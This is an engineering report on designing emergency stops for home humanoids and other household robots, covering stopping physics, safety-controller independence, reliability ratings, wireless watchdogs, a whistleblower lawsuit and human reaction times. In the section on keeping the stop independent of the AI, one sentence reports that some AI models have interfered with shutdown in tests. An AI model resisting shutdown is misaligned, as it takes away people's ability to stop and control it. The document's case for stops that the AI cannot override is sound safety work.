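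Ding and colleagues had not yet measured how stopping distance varies with speed, how often the system stops without cause, how reliably it resets and restarts, or how much packet loss the radio link tolerates. They planned 20 to 30 trials for each kind of interruption, including pressing the button while the robot walked or handled the cube, but reported no count of falls for these trials.

### How far the robot travels

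The 1.1-second total gives a rough upper limit on the distance. A robot that kept its full speed for the whole period would travel:

- **0.55 metres** at 0.5 metres per second, a slow shuffle
- **1.1 metres** at 1 metre per second, an unhurried human walk

If the robot slows down evenly, it covers a little over half of that. Ding and colleagues propose a more cautious formula, which adds a separate allowance for deceleration that they have not yet measured. None of these figures includes the time a person takes to notice the danger and press a button.

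Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the manual for a legged robot, tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors.

For a light curtain, the safe distance also depends on the person's movement. ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard at S = K × T + C, where K is the person's approach speed, T is the total stopping time and C allows for how far a hand can reach through before the curtain detects it. With the standard's walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a stopping time of 1.1 seconds, K × T is about 1.8 metres. The distance must be greater still if the robot is walking towards the person. Few kitchens have that much free space, so a sensor that stops a home humanoid only when someone comes close will often act too late. The robot should therefore already be moving slowly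 whenever people are in the room.

### Why a stop in mid-step takes longer

A humanoid can brake quickly when both feet are on the ground, because it has a wide base under its weight. If it freezes with one foot in the air, it usually topples, because its body is still moving forwards and carries its weight past the standing foot. It has to finish the step before stopping, putting its raised foot down where the body can come to rest above it.

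To stop, a walking robot has to put its foot on a spot that engineers call the capture point. In the simplest model, this point is v√(h/g) ahead of the robot's centre of mass, where v is the walking speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the centre of mass is 70 centimetres above the ground, the foot has to land 27 centimetres ahead of it at 1 metre per second and 53 centimetres ahead at 2 metres per second.

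So the stopping time depends on when someone presses the button, and the designer has to plan for the worst moment. Braking harder does not solve this because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a halt that is too abrupt can cause a fall. They suggest limiting the walking speed to the range from which the robot can recover, and recommend treating a failure of the balancing software as a fall hazard that needs physical protection.

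### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Some researchers want the robot to keep checking whether it could stop safely at that moment. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained such a monitor for a G1 humanoid that picked an object off a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They recorded the robot's states during the real task, replayed them in a simulator and triggered a stop from each one. They labelled a state unsafe if the simulated robot then fell or hit something. The monitor learned to predict these labels, and it can trigger a stop before the robot enters an unsafe state.

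On five new runs with the real robot, it identified 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. A robot that stopped at every warning would therefore often stop unnecessarily.

About 35% of the states sampled from the real robot's runs were unsafe to stop from, usually because the upper body hit something during the stop while the legs stayed still, rather than because the robot fell. The stopping routine moved the arms to a standard pose without accounting for nearby objects, and the risk was highest while the robot was picking something up or putting it down. In a home, the arms could hit a person. Designers can avoid many of these collisions by having the arms stop where they are, unless they need to move to keep the robot balanced.

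In simulation, the monitor also did worse on grippy floors, where a sharp stop is more likely to tip the robot over. Extra friction cut the share of unsafe states the monitor identified from 88.8% to 74.7%. A rubber mat could plausibly have a similar effect.

A stricter setting identified over 99% of unsafe states in simulation. Sun and colleagues argue that it therefore satisfies SIL 2, an industrial reliability grade, but such grades concern how rarely a whole safety function fails dangerously in use, and accuracy on simulated examples of one task cannot establish that. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, concluded that a learned monitor does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

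A monitor may influence how the robot stops, but it must never veto a person who presses the button. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for choosing how to stop. One estimator predicts the robot's chance of stopping upright, and another uses physical signals to estimate how close it is to falling. The robot tries to stay upright only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five readings, about a tenth of a second. Otherwise its joints switch to a damped mode, resisting movement like a door closer, and it falls.

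The stopping routine worked in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated attempts that started from recorded human movements. It succeeded more than 94% of the time at speeds below 2 metres per second, but became unreliable between 2 and 3 metres per second. A home robot has little reason to move that fast, so a speed limit would avoid many of the hard cases without requiring any prediction.

The decision rule prevents most uncontrolled falls but puts the robot on the floor more often, which matters in a home. In a separate test of 16,161 simulated stops, always trying to stay upright led to 797 falls. The rule wrongly approved only 31 of those attempts, but it also rejected 1,491 that would have succeeded. With the rule, the robot would have ended up on the floor about 2,290 times instead of 797. This is worthwhile only if a damped fall does much less harm than an uncontrolled one, which Long and colleagues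 did not test. They describe their fall routine as basic and expect others to replace it.

They also ran 150 trials on a real G1, using five movements of increasing difficulty. The robot fell in 28 of 30 trials of the hardest movement and in five of 90 trials of the three easiest. For the remaining movement, they report one fall in 30 in one place and a 50% rate in another. They didn't record the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the estimators' own readings, which is weaker evidence than direct observation. Even so, five apparent falls in 90 fairly easy stops suggest that twelve successes out of twelve may overstate how reliable such stops are.

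### Getting down, or never having to balance

A balanced stand is also a poor final state. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, but they have not established whether or when the robot would lose power. While the robot stands under power, the stop looks more like category 2, which ISO does not allow for emergency stops. The robot will also fall if its battery runs out before anyone comes. A home humanoid should therefore stand only briefly before moving into a posture that it can hold without power.

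**Crouching or lying down** achieves this. Digit crouches when it detects a possible safety problem and lies in a fetal position when it powers off, according to The Information, as quoted by FutureParty. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) says the newer Digit 5 can stop or sit to avoid a collision when people are near. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. But crouching takes time and floor space, and the robot can come down on a dog. Crouching may be impossible on stairs, so a cautious designer would keep the robot off them while anyone is below.

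**Controlled falling** is the fallback when the robot cannot stay up. *Falling Robots* notes that a robot falling as a dead weight can badly damage its electronics and mechanical parts. Much of the research that Long and colleagues cite likewise aims to limit damage to the robot. In a home, the direction of the fall matters more, because the robot could land on a child.

**Lighter bodies** reduce the harm from a fall when all other safeguards fail. The energy of a fall is roughly the robot's weight multiplied by the height of its centre of mass. If the centre of mass is halfway up the body, Unitree's 27-kilogram R1 releases about 160 joules, like a 17-kilogram weight dropped from one metre. The taller, 70-kilogram H2 releases about 620 joules, like a 63-kilogram weight dropped from the same height. Some humanoids are approaching 200 pounds (91 kilograms), according to Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid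 safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*.

**A base that stays upright without power** removes most of the problem. *Falling Robots* explains that static stability takes at least three legs, or very large feet on a two-legged robot. A wide wheeled base also works, and Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as a bigger safety risk near people than similar wheeled machines. A robot with a stable base can usually make a category 1 stop and then lose power, like a factory machine. The designer still has to check that it won't tip when holding its heaviest load with its arms stretched out.

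A wheeled robot can still roll down a slope after its motors stop. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes a robot that prevents this by keeping torque on its stopped motors. A spring-applied brake would also hold the robot in place, even with a flat battery. The main drawback of a wheeled robot is that it cannot climb stairs, but a household that can accept this gets a robot that is much easier to stop safely than a walking one.

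## Keeping the stop independent of the AI

A safe state protects people only if the signal to stop reaches the motors. If that signal passes through the computer that runs the AI, one crash can both cause the dangerous movement and disable the stop. Designers avoid this with an independent stop path, a route from the control to the motors that works even if the AI and its computer fail. (Software agents need the same separation, but between the control and the agent's permissions.)

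Ordinary faults, such as a frozen program or a loose connector, are reason enough to build a stop that works independently of the AI. Some AI models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, though they did so much less often in realistic scenarios.

### Five routes from a person to the motors

| Route | What must still work | A single failure that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken request to the AI | Microphone, speech recognition, AI model, main computer, motor controllers, and often the internet | The model misunderstands the request |
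| Phone app through the cloud | Phone, login, internet at both ends, the company's servers, main computer, motor controllers | The home router drops its connection |
| Button that software on the main computer reads | Main computer, its software, motor controllers | The main computer freezes |
| Button wired to a separate safety controller | Safety controller, and a switch or motor controller that responds to it | The only output switch sticks closed |
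| Switch that removes motor power | The switch's own contacts | The contacts weld together |

A spoken request fails in the least predictable ways because a model has to interpret the words. "Stop" could mean stop moving or stop talking. A simple word detector on its own chip, wired to the safety controller, would bypass the AI. But a television could still trigger the detector, and a screaming child could drown out the command, so it should only supplement a physical control.

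**The cloud route** fails if any one of its links fails. Suppose the phone, its connection, the company's servers, the home router, the robot's radio and its main computer each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The whole route then works about 99.4% of the time, which leaves roughly 52 hours a year when the app cannot stop the robot. A server outage would also disable the stop in every customer's home at once. Connecting the phone directly to the robot avoids the servers, but the stop still depends on the robot's main computer.

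**A button that the main computer reads** can mislead people, because it may look exactly like a proper emergency stop but can fail if the computer freezes. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a remote-controlled robot with two arms on a wheeled base, whose main computer hung completely once during testing. The team had fitted an external device that detects a hang and forces a restart, after which the robot resumes work automatically, all within a minute.

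That suited a competition in which nobody could step in to help. In a home, an automatic restart must not clear an emergency stop, so the record that someone pressed the button must be kept outside the main computer, and a mechanical latch does this well.

**A separate safety controller** is a small, single-purpose computer, usually with two processors that check each other. Its program is short, so engineers can test it thoroughly. Such parts are now on sale for humanoids. Synapticon's *POSITRON Safety AI x NVIDIA Halos* (2026) advertises safety computers and certified actuators, though this is a vendor's description of its own products.

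The AI may request a stop from the safety controller, but it should not be able to cancel a stop, reset the controller or raise its speed limits. The main computer also should not be able to rewrite the safety controller's program during a routine update, because a faulty update could then disable both the main computer and the controller.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens made a similar distinction when they tested the G1 humanoid. Their robot had an extra obstacle stop that used its own laser scanner, but they left it out of the safety case because they had not established its reliability or independence.

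**A switch that removes motor power** needs the fewest working parts. It works when the software has crashed, the Wi-Fi is down and the battery is flat. Its drawbacks come from what the robot does without power.

### Detection, evaluation and reaction

Engineers divide a safety function into three steps. Detection turns an event, such as a press, into a signal. Evaluation checks the signal and produces a command. Reaction carries out the command, for instance by cutting the power.

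Ding and colleagues illustrate the steps with a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop built around the S7-1500 industrial controller. The button has two contacts. An input module reads and compares them, the controller determines whether to stop the machine, and an output module releases two contactors, heavy-duty switches that can each cut the power on their own.

The usual wiring for such a button makes many faults harmless. PLCnext's *Details of the application example* describes a button with two normally closed contacts, which both carry current until someone presses the button. A press or a broken wire interrupts the current, which stops the machine. If only one contact opens, the controller can detect a fault.

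The stop fails if any of the three steps fails. When failures are rare, the chance that at least one step fails is very nearly the sum of the separate chances, so engineers add the failure rates:

| Step | Dangerous failures per hour | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the button and its two contacts | 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ | 12% |
| Evaluation: input module, controller and output module | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 68% |
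| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 20% |
| **Total** | **about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹** | |

A dangerous failure here is a fault that would keep the stop from working when somebody needs it. A fault that stops the machine for no reason is a nuisance but doesn't count as dangerous.

Each step's rate depends on how much redundancy it has, how long its parts last, what proportion of dangerous faults it detects by itself, and how well it resists faults that affect both channels. In the Siemens example, the checks on the button and on the contactors each catch at least 99% of dangerous faults.

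### What the numbers mean over a product's life

A rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour is one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or 15,500 years. If 100,000 robots with this stop ran continuously for ten years, about 64 of them would at some point have a stop that did not work. For one robot running for 20 years, the chance of such a failure is about 0.13%, or 1 in 780.

Each performance level in ISO 13849-1 is a band of these hourly rates. The last column below converts each band into the chance of a dangerous failure over ten years of continuous operation.

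| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 8–23% |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0.9–8% |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.09–0.9% |

The Siemens example easily reaches level e. At the bottom of level c, the emergency stop would fail on nearly a quarter of robots at some point in ten years. Most of those failures would never hurt anyone, because someone would have to need the stop while it was broken. But a successful home robot could sell in the hundreds of thousands, and its owners won't test the button the way factory staff do. That strengthens the case for level d when the button is the main protection.

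Moving up a level doesn't always require a radically different design. The example circuits in a safety manual from Wieland Electric, a component manufacturer, reach level c with one channel and level d with two. Level e adds a check for short circuits between the two channels, because wires that touch can keep current flowing after someone presses the button. However, PLCnext's *Additional application examples* warns that using its ready-made emergency stop software is not enough by itself to reach a given level, because the rating depends on the whole application.

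These rates are also less exact than they look. For the same Siemens equipment, a parallel standard, IEC 62061, gives a total of 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, about 70% higher. It rates the contactors five times worse and the button nearly eight times better. An assessor should therefore rely only on the order of magnitude. The rates also don't cover a button that a child cannot reach, or a designated safe state that turns out to be unsafe.

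They also assume that the equipment's self-checks run. A controller can detect a welded contactor only by trying to open it, and in a home the button may go unpressed for years. The robot should therefore run this check itself, for example by opening its contactors each time it docks, and stay docked if one fails to open.

### Why two channels can fail together

Two channels help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. When a single fault disables both, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Water in a connector, overheating, or a bug in software that both channels run can cause one.

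Suppose each of the two channels fails dangerously at a rate of one in a million per hour, and somebody checks both once a year. Each then has about a 0.9% chance of failing within the year. If the failures were fully independent, the chance of losing both would be about 1 in 13,000. If 10% of failures disabled both channels at once, it would be about 1 in 1,100, or about twelve times as high. The Siemens example uses 10% as a conservative assumption in its IEC 62061 calculation.

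Independent failures add about (λT)² to the chance that both channels fail, and shared failures add about βλT, where λ is the failure rate of one channel, T is the time between checks and β is the fraction of failures that affect both channels. Because λT is small, the shared term is much larger, so using better components in both channels helps less than separating them. ISO 13849-1 gives points for measures against shared failures, such as separate wiring and different technologies, and requires a redundant design to score at least 65.

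**Sharing a computer** is the clearest mistake, because two buttons give no redundancy against a crash if the same computer reads both. The G1 cell had a less obvious version of this problem, since a crash of the robot's onboard computer could have cut off the stop command and made the robot lose its balance at the same time. Ding and colleagues make no reliability claim for this part of the chain, so the cell as a whole has no failure rate to compare with the Siemens example.

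Sharing a battery is a problem only if stopping takes energy. A mower with a spring-applied brake stops when its battery dies, so both of its stop channels can use that battery. A humanoid needs power to stop without falling, and if its battery failed, a second safety controller on the same battery would lose power just as the robot began to fall.

A humanoid therefore needs a reserve power supply, which doesn't have to store much energy. A robot that draws 500 watts and takes five seconds to halt and crouch uses 2,500 joules, or about 0.7 watt-hours. A phone battery stores around 15 watt-hours, although most could not deliver 500 watts. The reserve would have to power the balancing computer and sensors as well as the motors, and the robot would have to test it regularly.

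### Wireless stops

A wireless button lets a person stop a robot without approaching it, but the stop then depends on a radio link. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes how that link failed during preparations to deploy two remote-controlled rubbish bins in New York plazas. In early testing, a robot went out of range just before the stop command reached it. Its motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received, and no software on the operators' side could stop it.

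The operators used a hold-to-run control, so letting go of a button stopped the motors. But the stop signal also had to travel by radio, so it could not stop a robot that was out of range. Bu and colleagues solved this problem with a watchdog timer on the motor controller board. The operators' equipment sent a steady stream of messages, even when the robot was meant to stand still. If no message arrived for one second, the board shut off the motors.

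The watchdog has to be close to the motors, because a watchdog on the main computer would freeze when that computer did. The messages it monitors also have to come from the person's remote. If the main computer keeps repeating the last command after the link to the remote has failed, the motor controller still receives a steady stream of messages and the watchdog never stops the motors.

PROFIsafe, the industrial protocol in the G1 cell, guards against this by giving each message a number, a checksum and a deadline, so the receiver can detect a message that is missing, repeated, corrupted or late. The radio can then be ordinary Wi-Fi. Bu and colleagues add that discarding old commands that have not been carried out may help, since a robot that works through a backlog when its connection returns could start moving again unexpectedly.

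A shorter **timeout** stops the robot sooner but causes more false stops when the network is briefly slow. At one metre per second, the bins' one-second timeout lets a robot travel a metre before the motors shut off. At the same speed, the G1 cell's 192-millisecond limit would allow about 19 centimetres before the robot began to slow down. Ding and colleagues could keep their timeout short partly because the robot stayed within range of a single access point. Many homes have several access points, and the handover between them adds delay. A dedicated radio link between the remote and the robot avoids that delay.

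**Flat batteries** are dangerous in a remote that transmits only when someone presses it, because a dead remote looks the same as a working one. A remote that transmits continuously is safer because the robot stops when it loses the signal. Continuous transmission drains the battery faster, but the remote only has to transmit while the robot is active. The remote should warn people well before its battery runs out, and a charging cradle on the robot's dock would give them an obvious place to keep it.

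Pairing can go wrong if the remote loses its connection to the robot, in which case the robot should not start, or if a person picks up the remote for another machine. Bu and colleagues recommend labelling the controllers of identical robots as well as the robots themselves, so that faults can be sorted out without walking over to the robot and spoiling the study. Labels would also help a frightened person choose between two remotes at home. It would be better, though, for any remote to stop every robot in the household, while each robot still needs its own reset.

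**Interference** from a neighbour's network or a microwave oven can block a stop command. Lenz and colleagues sent their robot's arm commands over two Wi-Fi bands at once, so that trouble on one band would not interrupt them. Both Wi-Fi adapters were in the same computer, so a crash could still have interrupted the commands. Sending a stop command twice is worthwhile, but only a watchdog covers the case where neither copy arrives.

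Even a good wireless stop should supplement a button on the robot, which nobody can lose behind the sofa.

### Holding still or cutting power

Lenz and colleagues' NimbRo robot had two emergency stops with different functions. Both mattered because the robot weighed about 140 kilograms and was meant to touch and interact with people.

The wireless stop made the arms and head hold their positions and removed power from the wheels. A helper could then push the robot away, or press buttons on the arms and move them by hand. The other stop was on the robot and disconnected the battery, which shut down the motors, the sensors and the main computer. The arms had mechanical brakes that held each joint when the power went off.

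Having the robot hold still is usually safer for the people nearby, particularly if someone is caught in an arm, but it works only while the electronics that hold the arms are functioning. Disconnecting the battery works even when the main computer has stopped responding.

An assessor can understand the hardware switch in an afternoon, and a software update cannot change it. It works the same way regardless of how the AI works or which model the manufacturer installs next year. Two monitored contactors also have a known failure rate, while nobody has yet established one for a humanoid stopping while keeping its balance.

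The case against relying on it alone is also strong:

- **Falls.** A walking robot topples, and an arm without brakes drops.
- **Lost braking.** A wheeled robot with rolling resistance equal to 2% of its weight coasts about 2.5 metres from a speed of one metre per second. Powered braking at two metres per second squared stops it in 25 centimetres.
- **Lost information.** A robot with no power can't sound an alarm, show that it has stopped or record what happened.
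- **Cost.** Contactors, brakes and a safety controller make up a larger share of the price of a $4,300 humanoid than of a $20,000 one.

A relay that connects a motor's terminals together when the power fails can reduce some of these problems. It makes many motors resist turning, which slows a rolling robot or a sinking arm without using the battery, but it cannot keep a humanoid upright.

### One press, several layers

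NimbRo's two separate stops worked for a trained crew who knew which one to use. A frightened visitor should not have to choose, so a home robot needs one button that triggers both stops in order.

1. The press opens two contacts and latches mechanically.
2. The safety controller starts a controlled stop, with the arms and wheels braking under power.
3. The same press starts an independent timer.
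4. When the timer runs out, contactors cut the motor power, whether or not the controlled stop has worked.
5. Spring-applied brakes hold anything that could still roll or drop.

This is a category 1 stop with a timer as a backup. If everything works, the robot is already still when it loses power. If the safety controller fails, the timer still cuts the power, but the robot stops later and more roughly. The designer should set the timer slightly longer than the longest stopping time measured in tests, because a longer margin gives a runaway arm more time to do harm.

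The timer is harder to set for a humanoid, which may not have finished crouching when the timer cuts the power. If the robot is thrashing, leaving the power on could be worse than letting it fall, but not if it is standing still with a stuck knee. A reasonable compromise is to let the safety controller delay the cut once, for a few seconds, if separate sensors show that the joints are still. The main computer must not be able to request this delay.

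Vacuums and mowers can skip the controlled stop and the timer and cut the power immediately. All of these products can keep the app and the voice command for pausing, provided that the manufacturer does not count them as emergency stops.

### The Figure lawsuit

Commercial pressure can also work against an independent stop. Robert Gruendel alleges that this happened at Figure AI, a Californian company developing humanoids for workplaces and homes, where he was head of product safety. He sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

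Gruendel wanted an emergency stop to protect employees who worked near the robots. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, his complaint alleges that Figure at first cooperated, then more or less abandoned the effort. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) lists an emergency stop certification among the safety measures that the company allegedly removed or downgraded. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), from the law firm DDG, reports that he recommended maintaining a certified emergency stop. According to Futurism, the complaint also alleges that the company removed another safety feature because its chief engineer disliked how it looked.

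Accounts differ on whether Figure ever started work on an emergency stop. DigiconAsia's *AI startup sued by whistleblower for alleged unsafe humanoid robots* (2025) says that Figure rejected proposals for emergency stop buttons, which would mean the work never started. The other accounts suggest that the company began developing a certified stop and then abandoned it. A robot can have a working stop button without certification, so the allegation does not establish that Figure's robots had no stop at all.

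Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, a few weeks after giving him a raise. He says the company cited a change in business direction but really dismissed him for his safety complaints. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that he was "terminated for poor performance" and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". By early December 2026 none of the claims had been tested at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

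## How fast people can react, and where to put the control

Even with an independent stop path, a robot keeps moving until somebody operates the stop. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured reaction times, mostly in adults working beside factory robot arms. Designers can use these results to estimate how far a home robot will travel before it stops, and therefore how close the control has to be.

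### Perceiving, deciding and moving

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide a person's response time into three parts:

T = Tp + Td + Tm

A person needs time to perceive the robot's movement (Tp), decide whether it is dangerous (Td) and move a hand to the stop button (Tm). A robot that is d metres away and approaches at v metres per second arrives after d/v seconds, so the person presses the button too late if the total time, T = Tp + Td + Tm, is longer than d/v. The robot can also hit a person who notices the movement in time but wrongly judges it to be safe.

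**Perceiving** the movement typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. It takes longer if the arm is small, slow or hard to see against its background, or if the person is concentrating on something else.

**Deciding** is harder to model. Helander and colleagues use signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a meaningful signal from noise. An ideal observer presses the button once a movement looks at least β times more typical of a dangerous movement than of a safe one, where

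β = (1 − p)/p × (a + c)/(b + d)

Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous. For a safe movement, a is the value of leaving the robot alone and c is the loss from stopping it needlessly. For a dangerous movement, b is the loss from failing to stop the robot and d is the value of stopping it.

If one movement in 1,000 is dangerous, and 1,000 times as much is at stake in a dangerous movement as in a safe one, β is about 1. If a better robot moves dangerously only once in 100,000 times, with the same stakes, β rises to about 100, so the observer should wait for much stronger evidence. According to Helander and colleagues, people adjust their threshold less than the theory recommends. They still need more evidence to stop a more reliable robot, which is a problem for home robots. A designer can offset this by making an unnecessary stop easy to undo.

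**Moving** the hand follows Fitts' law, a standard formula for aimed movements:

Tm = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. For a button 30 centimetres away:

- A 2.5-centimetre button gives log₂(12.5), or about 3.64, so the movement takes 0.26 to 0.44 seconds.
- A 4-centimetre button gives log₂(8), which is 3, so it takes 0.21 to 0.36 seconds.

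The larger button saves 0.05 to 0.08 seconds. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 2 to 4 centimetres in that time. Doubling the distance to the larger button adds only about 0.07 to 0.11 seconds, but the formula applies only to a control within arm's reach. If the person has to get up and walk, the delay grows by seconds, so keeping the control within reach matters much more than its size.

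### What the experiments found

Helander and colleagues tested part of their model in a small pilot. Nine men aged 20 to 60 watched a robot arm repeat the same movement 20 to 30 times and hit an emergency button whenever it overshot its target, which happened three times per series. They took about 0.40 seconds to react when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second and 0.25 seconds at 45, presumably because the faster overshoot was easier to see. The faster arm still travelled further before it stopped, 10.9 centimetres compared with 6. These reaction times are close to a best case because the men had practised and knew what to look for.

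Surprise makes some people much slower. In an experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues (1984), which Helander and colleagues describe, people pressed a button on a handheld control to raise a robot arm, but the arm came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop, but response times varied widely, and two standard deviations above the mean was 1.42 seconds.

Japan's industrial safety association recommended a maximum robot arm speed of 14 centimetres per second because a worker programming a robot might have their face 20 to 30 centimetres away. At that speed, the arm travels about 20 centimetres in 1.42 seconds. American and international standards allowed 25 centimetres per second, at which the arm would travel about 36 centimetres in the same time. Helander and colleagues called that limit "clearly arbitrary", but it is still the reduced speed in the 2025 edition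 of ISO 10218.

Age and distraction slow people down further. *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged* (Fukaya, 1993) describes an experiment in Japan with nine people aged 64 to 75 and four aged 22 to 24. Each held a stop button in one hand. In most conditions they touched a medium-sized industrial robot with the other hand, and it started moving at a random moment. In the hardest condition they also read numbers off a screen, adding one to each digit and saying the result aloud. The older group then took 440 ± 141 milliseconds to press the button, and the younger group took 292 ± 91.

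A reasonable planning figure for a slow response with the control already in hand is 0.86 seconds, which is three standard deviations above the older group's mean. Fukaya compared this with the 0.5 seconds that an arm moving at one metre per second takes to reach someone standing half a metre away.

Reaction times differed widely between individuals. Three of the nine older people were about as fast as the younger group, and the two groups did not differ significantly when their only task was to monitor the robot. The planning figure may be too optimistic for a home, because people responded faster when they felt the robot move than when they only saw it, and few people will have a hand on their robot when it malfunctions.

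Fukaya's preliminary trials, with a smaller robot, help to show what else costs time:

- **Hand position.** People took 0.39 seconds with a hand on the button and 0.72 with the hand elsewhere. The extra 0.33 seconds is in line with Fitts' law.
- **Waiting.** With a hand on the button, they took 0.61 seconds when they had been reading for two or three minutes before the robot moved. With the hand elsewhere, they took 0.92.
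- **Relying on hearing.** Without seeing or touching the robot, people missed its start in 30% of trials at 50 centimetres and in half of them at 150 centimetres, in a room about as noisy as an office.

Quiet motors, though pleasant to live with, therefore give little warning to someone facing the other way. 1X's product page, *NEO*, advertises the company's home humanoid as quieter than a modern refrigerator.

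Poor light has a similar effect. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, tested nine students and industrial workers, and found that a robot travelled further before they stopped it when the light was 10 lux, about as dim as a hallway at night. Brightening the room beyond 100 lux made no difference. The robot also travelled further when the movement began at the edge of their vision or when they had a more demanding task. Beauchamp recommended that robots move no faster than 17 centimetres per second near people who had no hold-to-run control.

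Even a person whose only job is to watch the robot needs time to recognise a dangerous movement. *Somatic Safety* (2025) includes a timed account of a workshop in which a dancer moved with a robot arm while a colleague kept her hand over a red button. The arm changed direction towards the dancer's legs at 27 seconds, and the colleague pressed the button at 29 seconds, when the arm was already close to the dancer's thigh. The delay of about two seconds was far longer than the laboratory reaction times, although this is a single event timed to the nearest second, and the arm may not have looked dangerous at first.

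### The size and position of the button

Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured only the hand movement. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 held a mock robot control in one hand and rested three fingers of the other on a touch pad. When the robot moved erratically, they let go of the pad and hit the stop button. Collins tested buttons of half an inch and one inch (1.3 and 2.5 centimetres) in ten positions, and each man made 60 emergency stops after 20 practice stops.

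The men were faster with the larger button in every position, but only by about 0.01 seconds on average. Position mattered more. They took about 0.115 seconds when the larger button was on the front of the control, beside the pad, and 0.160 seconds when it was on the top edge. Collins suggests that reaching the edges took longer because the hand had to change direction. He recommends putting the stop on the same face as the other controls.

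On a home remote, being able to find the stop button by touch matters more than the time saved. The button should be on the front, much larger than the other controls and raised above them. The buttons for starting and steering the robot should be far enough away that a fumbling thumb cannot hit them.

People press an emergency stop button faster and miss it less often without the collar or flap that designers sometimes add to prevent accidental presses. A mushroom head about 7.5 centimetres across also works better than a flat button of 2.2 centimetres. Toddlers will press a big unguarded button, but if the robot stops safely, an occasional unwanted stop is a smaller problem than a missed one.

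### Hardly any evidence from homes

The main experiments, by Helander and colleagues, Fukaya, Collins and Beauchamp, involved 43 people in total. Most were men or young adults, all received instructions, and none is known to have been a child. The experiments all used factory robot arms and took place more than 30 years ago. More recent researchers have mostly studied how people feel about robots.

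*Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2025) reports a study in which 56 people worked beside a virtual robot arm. Their average fear, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very much), rose from 1.18 to 1.67 as the arm's speed tripled. The participants had all worked in factories, warehouses or stockrooms, and none had to stop the robot.

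In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid 1.18 metres tall walk towards 41 seated people at 0.4 metres per second. The participants clicked a mouse to stop it when it was as close as they found comfortable. On average, the robot ended up about 64 centimetres away with its arms down and about 98 centimetres away with its arms stretched out, measured from its centre to the centre of the chair. People felt less comfortable in a narrower room, but Gao and colleagues detected no change in the stopping distance.

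These were comfort stops by people aged 18 to 44 who were watching the robot with a mouse at hand, so the results don't show how quickly people would react in an emergency. But they do suggest that if people are content to let a robot come within arm's length, they may not think of stopping it until it is too close to stop in time.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how fast surprised people stop a robot in their own home. Until somebody does, designers should treat the factory results as optimistic.

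### From reaction time to distance

Suppose a robot approaches someone at 0.5 metres per second and has a stopping time of 1.0 second from the press, slightly less than the total for the Siemens humanoid. If it kept its full speed until the end, it would travel:

distance = speed × (time before the press + stopping time)

If a person with the control in hand needs 0.86 seconds, the robot travels 0.5 × 1.86, or about 0.9 metres. If they first have to walk for 2.5 seconds to reach the button, the robot travels 0.5 × 4.36, or about 2.2 metres. The table repeats the calculation for other people and speeds. The last column uses 1.4 metres per second, the walking speed 1X lists for NEO.

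| Person | Time before the press | At 0.25 m/s | At 0.5 m/s | At 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average older adult, distracted, control in hand | 0.44 s | 0.4 m | 0.7 m | 2.0 m |
| Slow older adult, distracted, control in hand | 0.86 s | 0.5 m | 0.9 m | 2.6 m |
| Slow response to a surprise, control in hand | 1.42 s | 0.6 m | 1.2 m | 3.4 m |
| Slow older adult who walks to the button | 3.36 s | 1.1 m | 2.2 m | 6.1 m |

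These distances are upper bounds for the times given, because a real robot slows down as it stops. If it slowed evenly over the whole second, the 0.9 metres would become about 0.7 and the 2.2 metres about 1.9. A robot in a home could still travel further than these bounds, because someone who is asleep or doesn't realise that the robot is malfunctioning could take far longer than 3.36 seconds to react, and a faster robot may also need more than a second to stop.

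The same calculation gives the highest speed at which a stop would work. If the robot starts half a metre from the slow older adult, the limit is 0.27 metres per second when the control is in their hand. It falls to 0.11 metres per second if they have to walk to the button, which is too slow for the robot to get much housework done.

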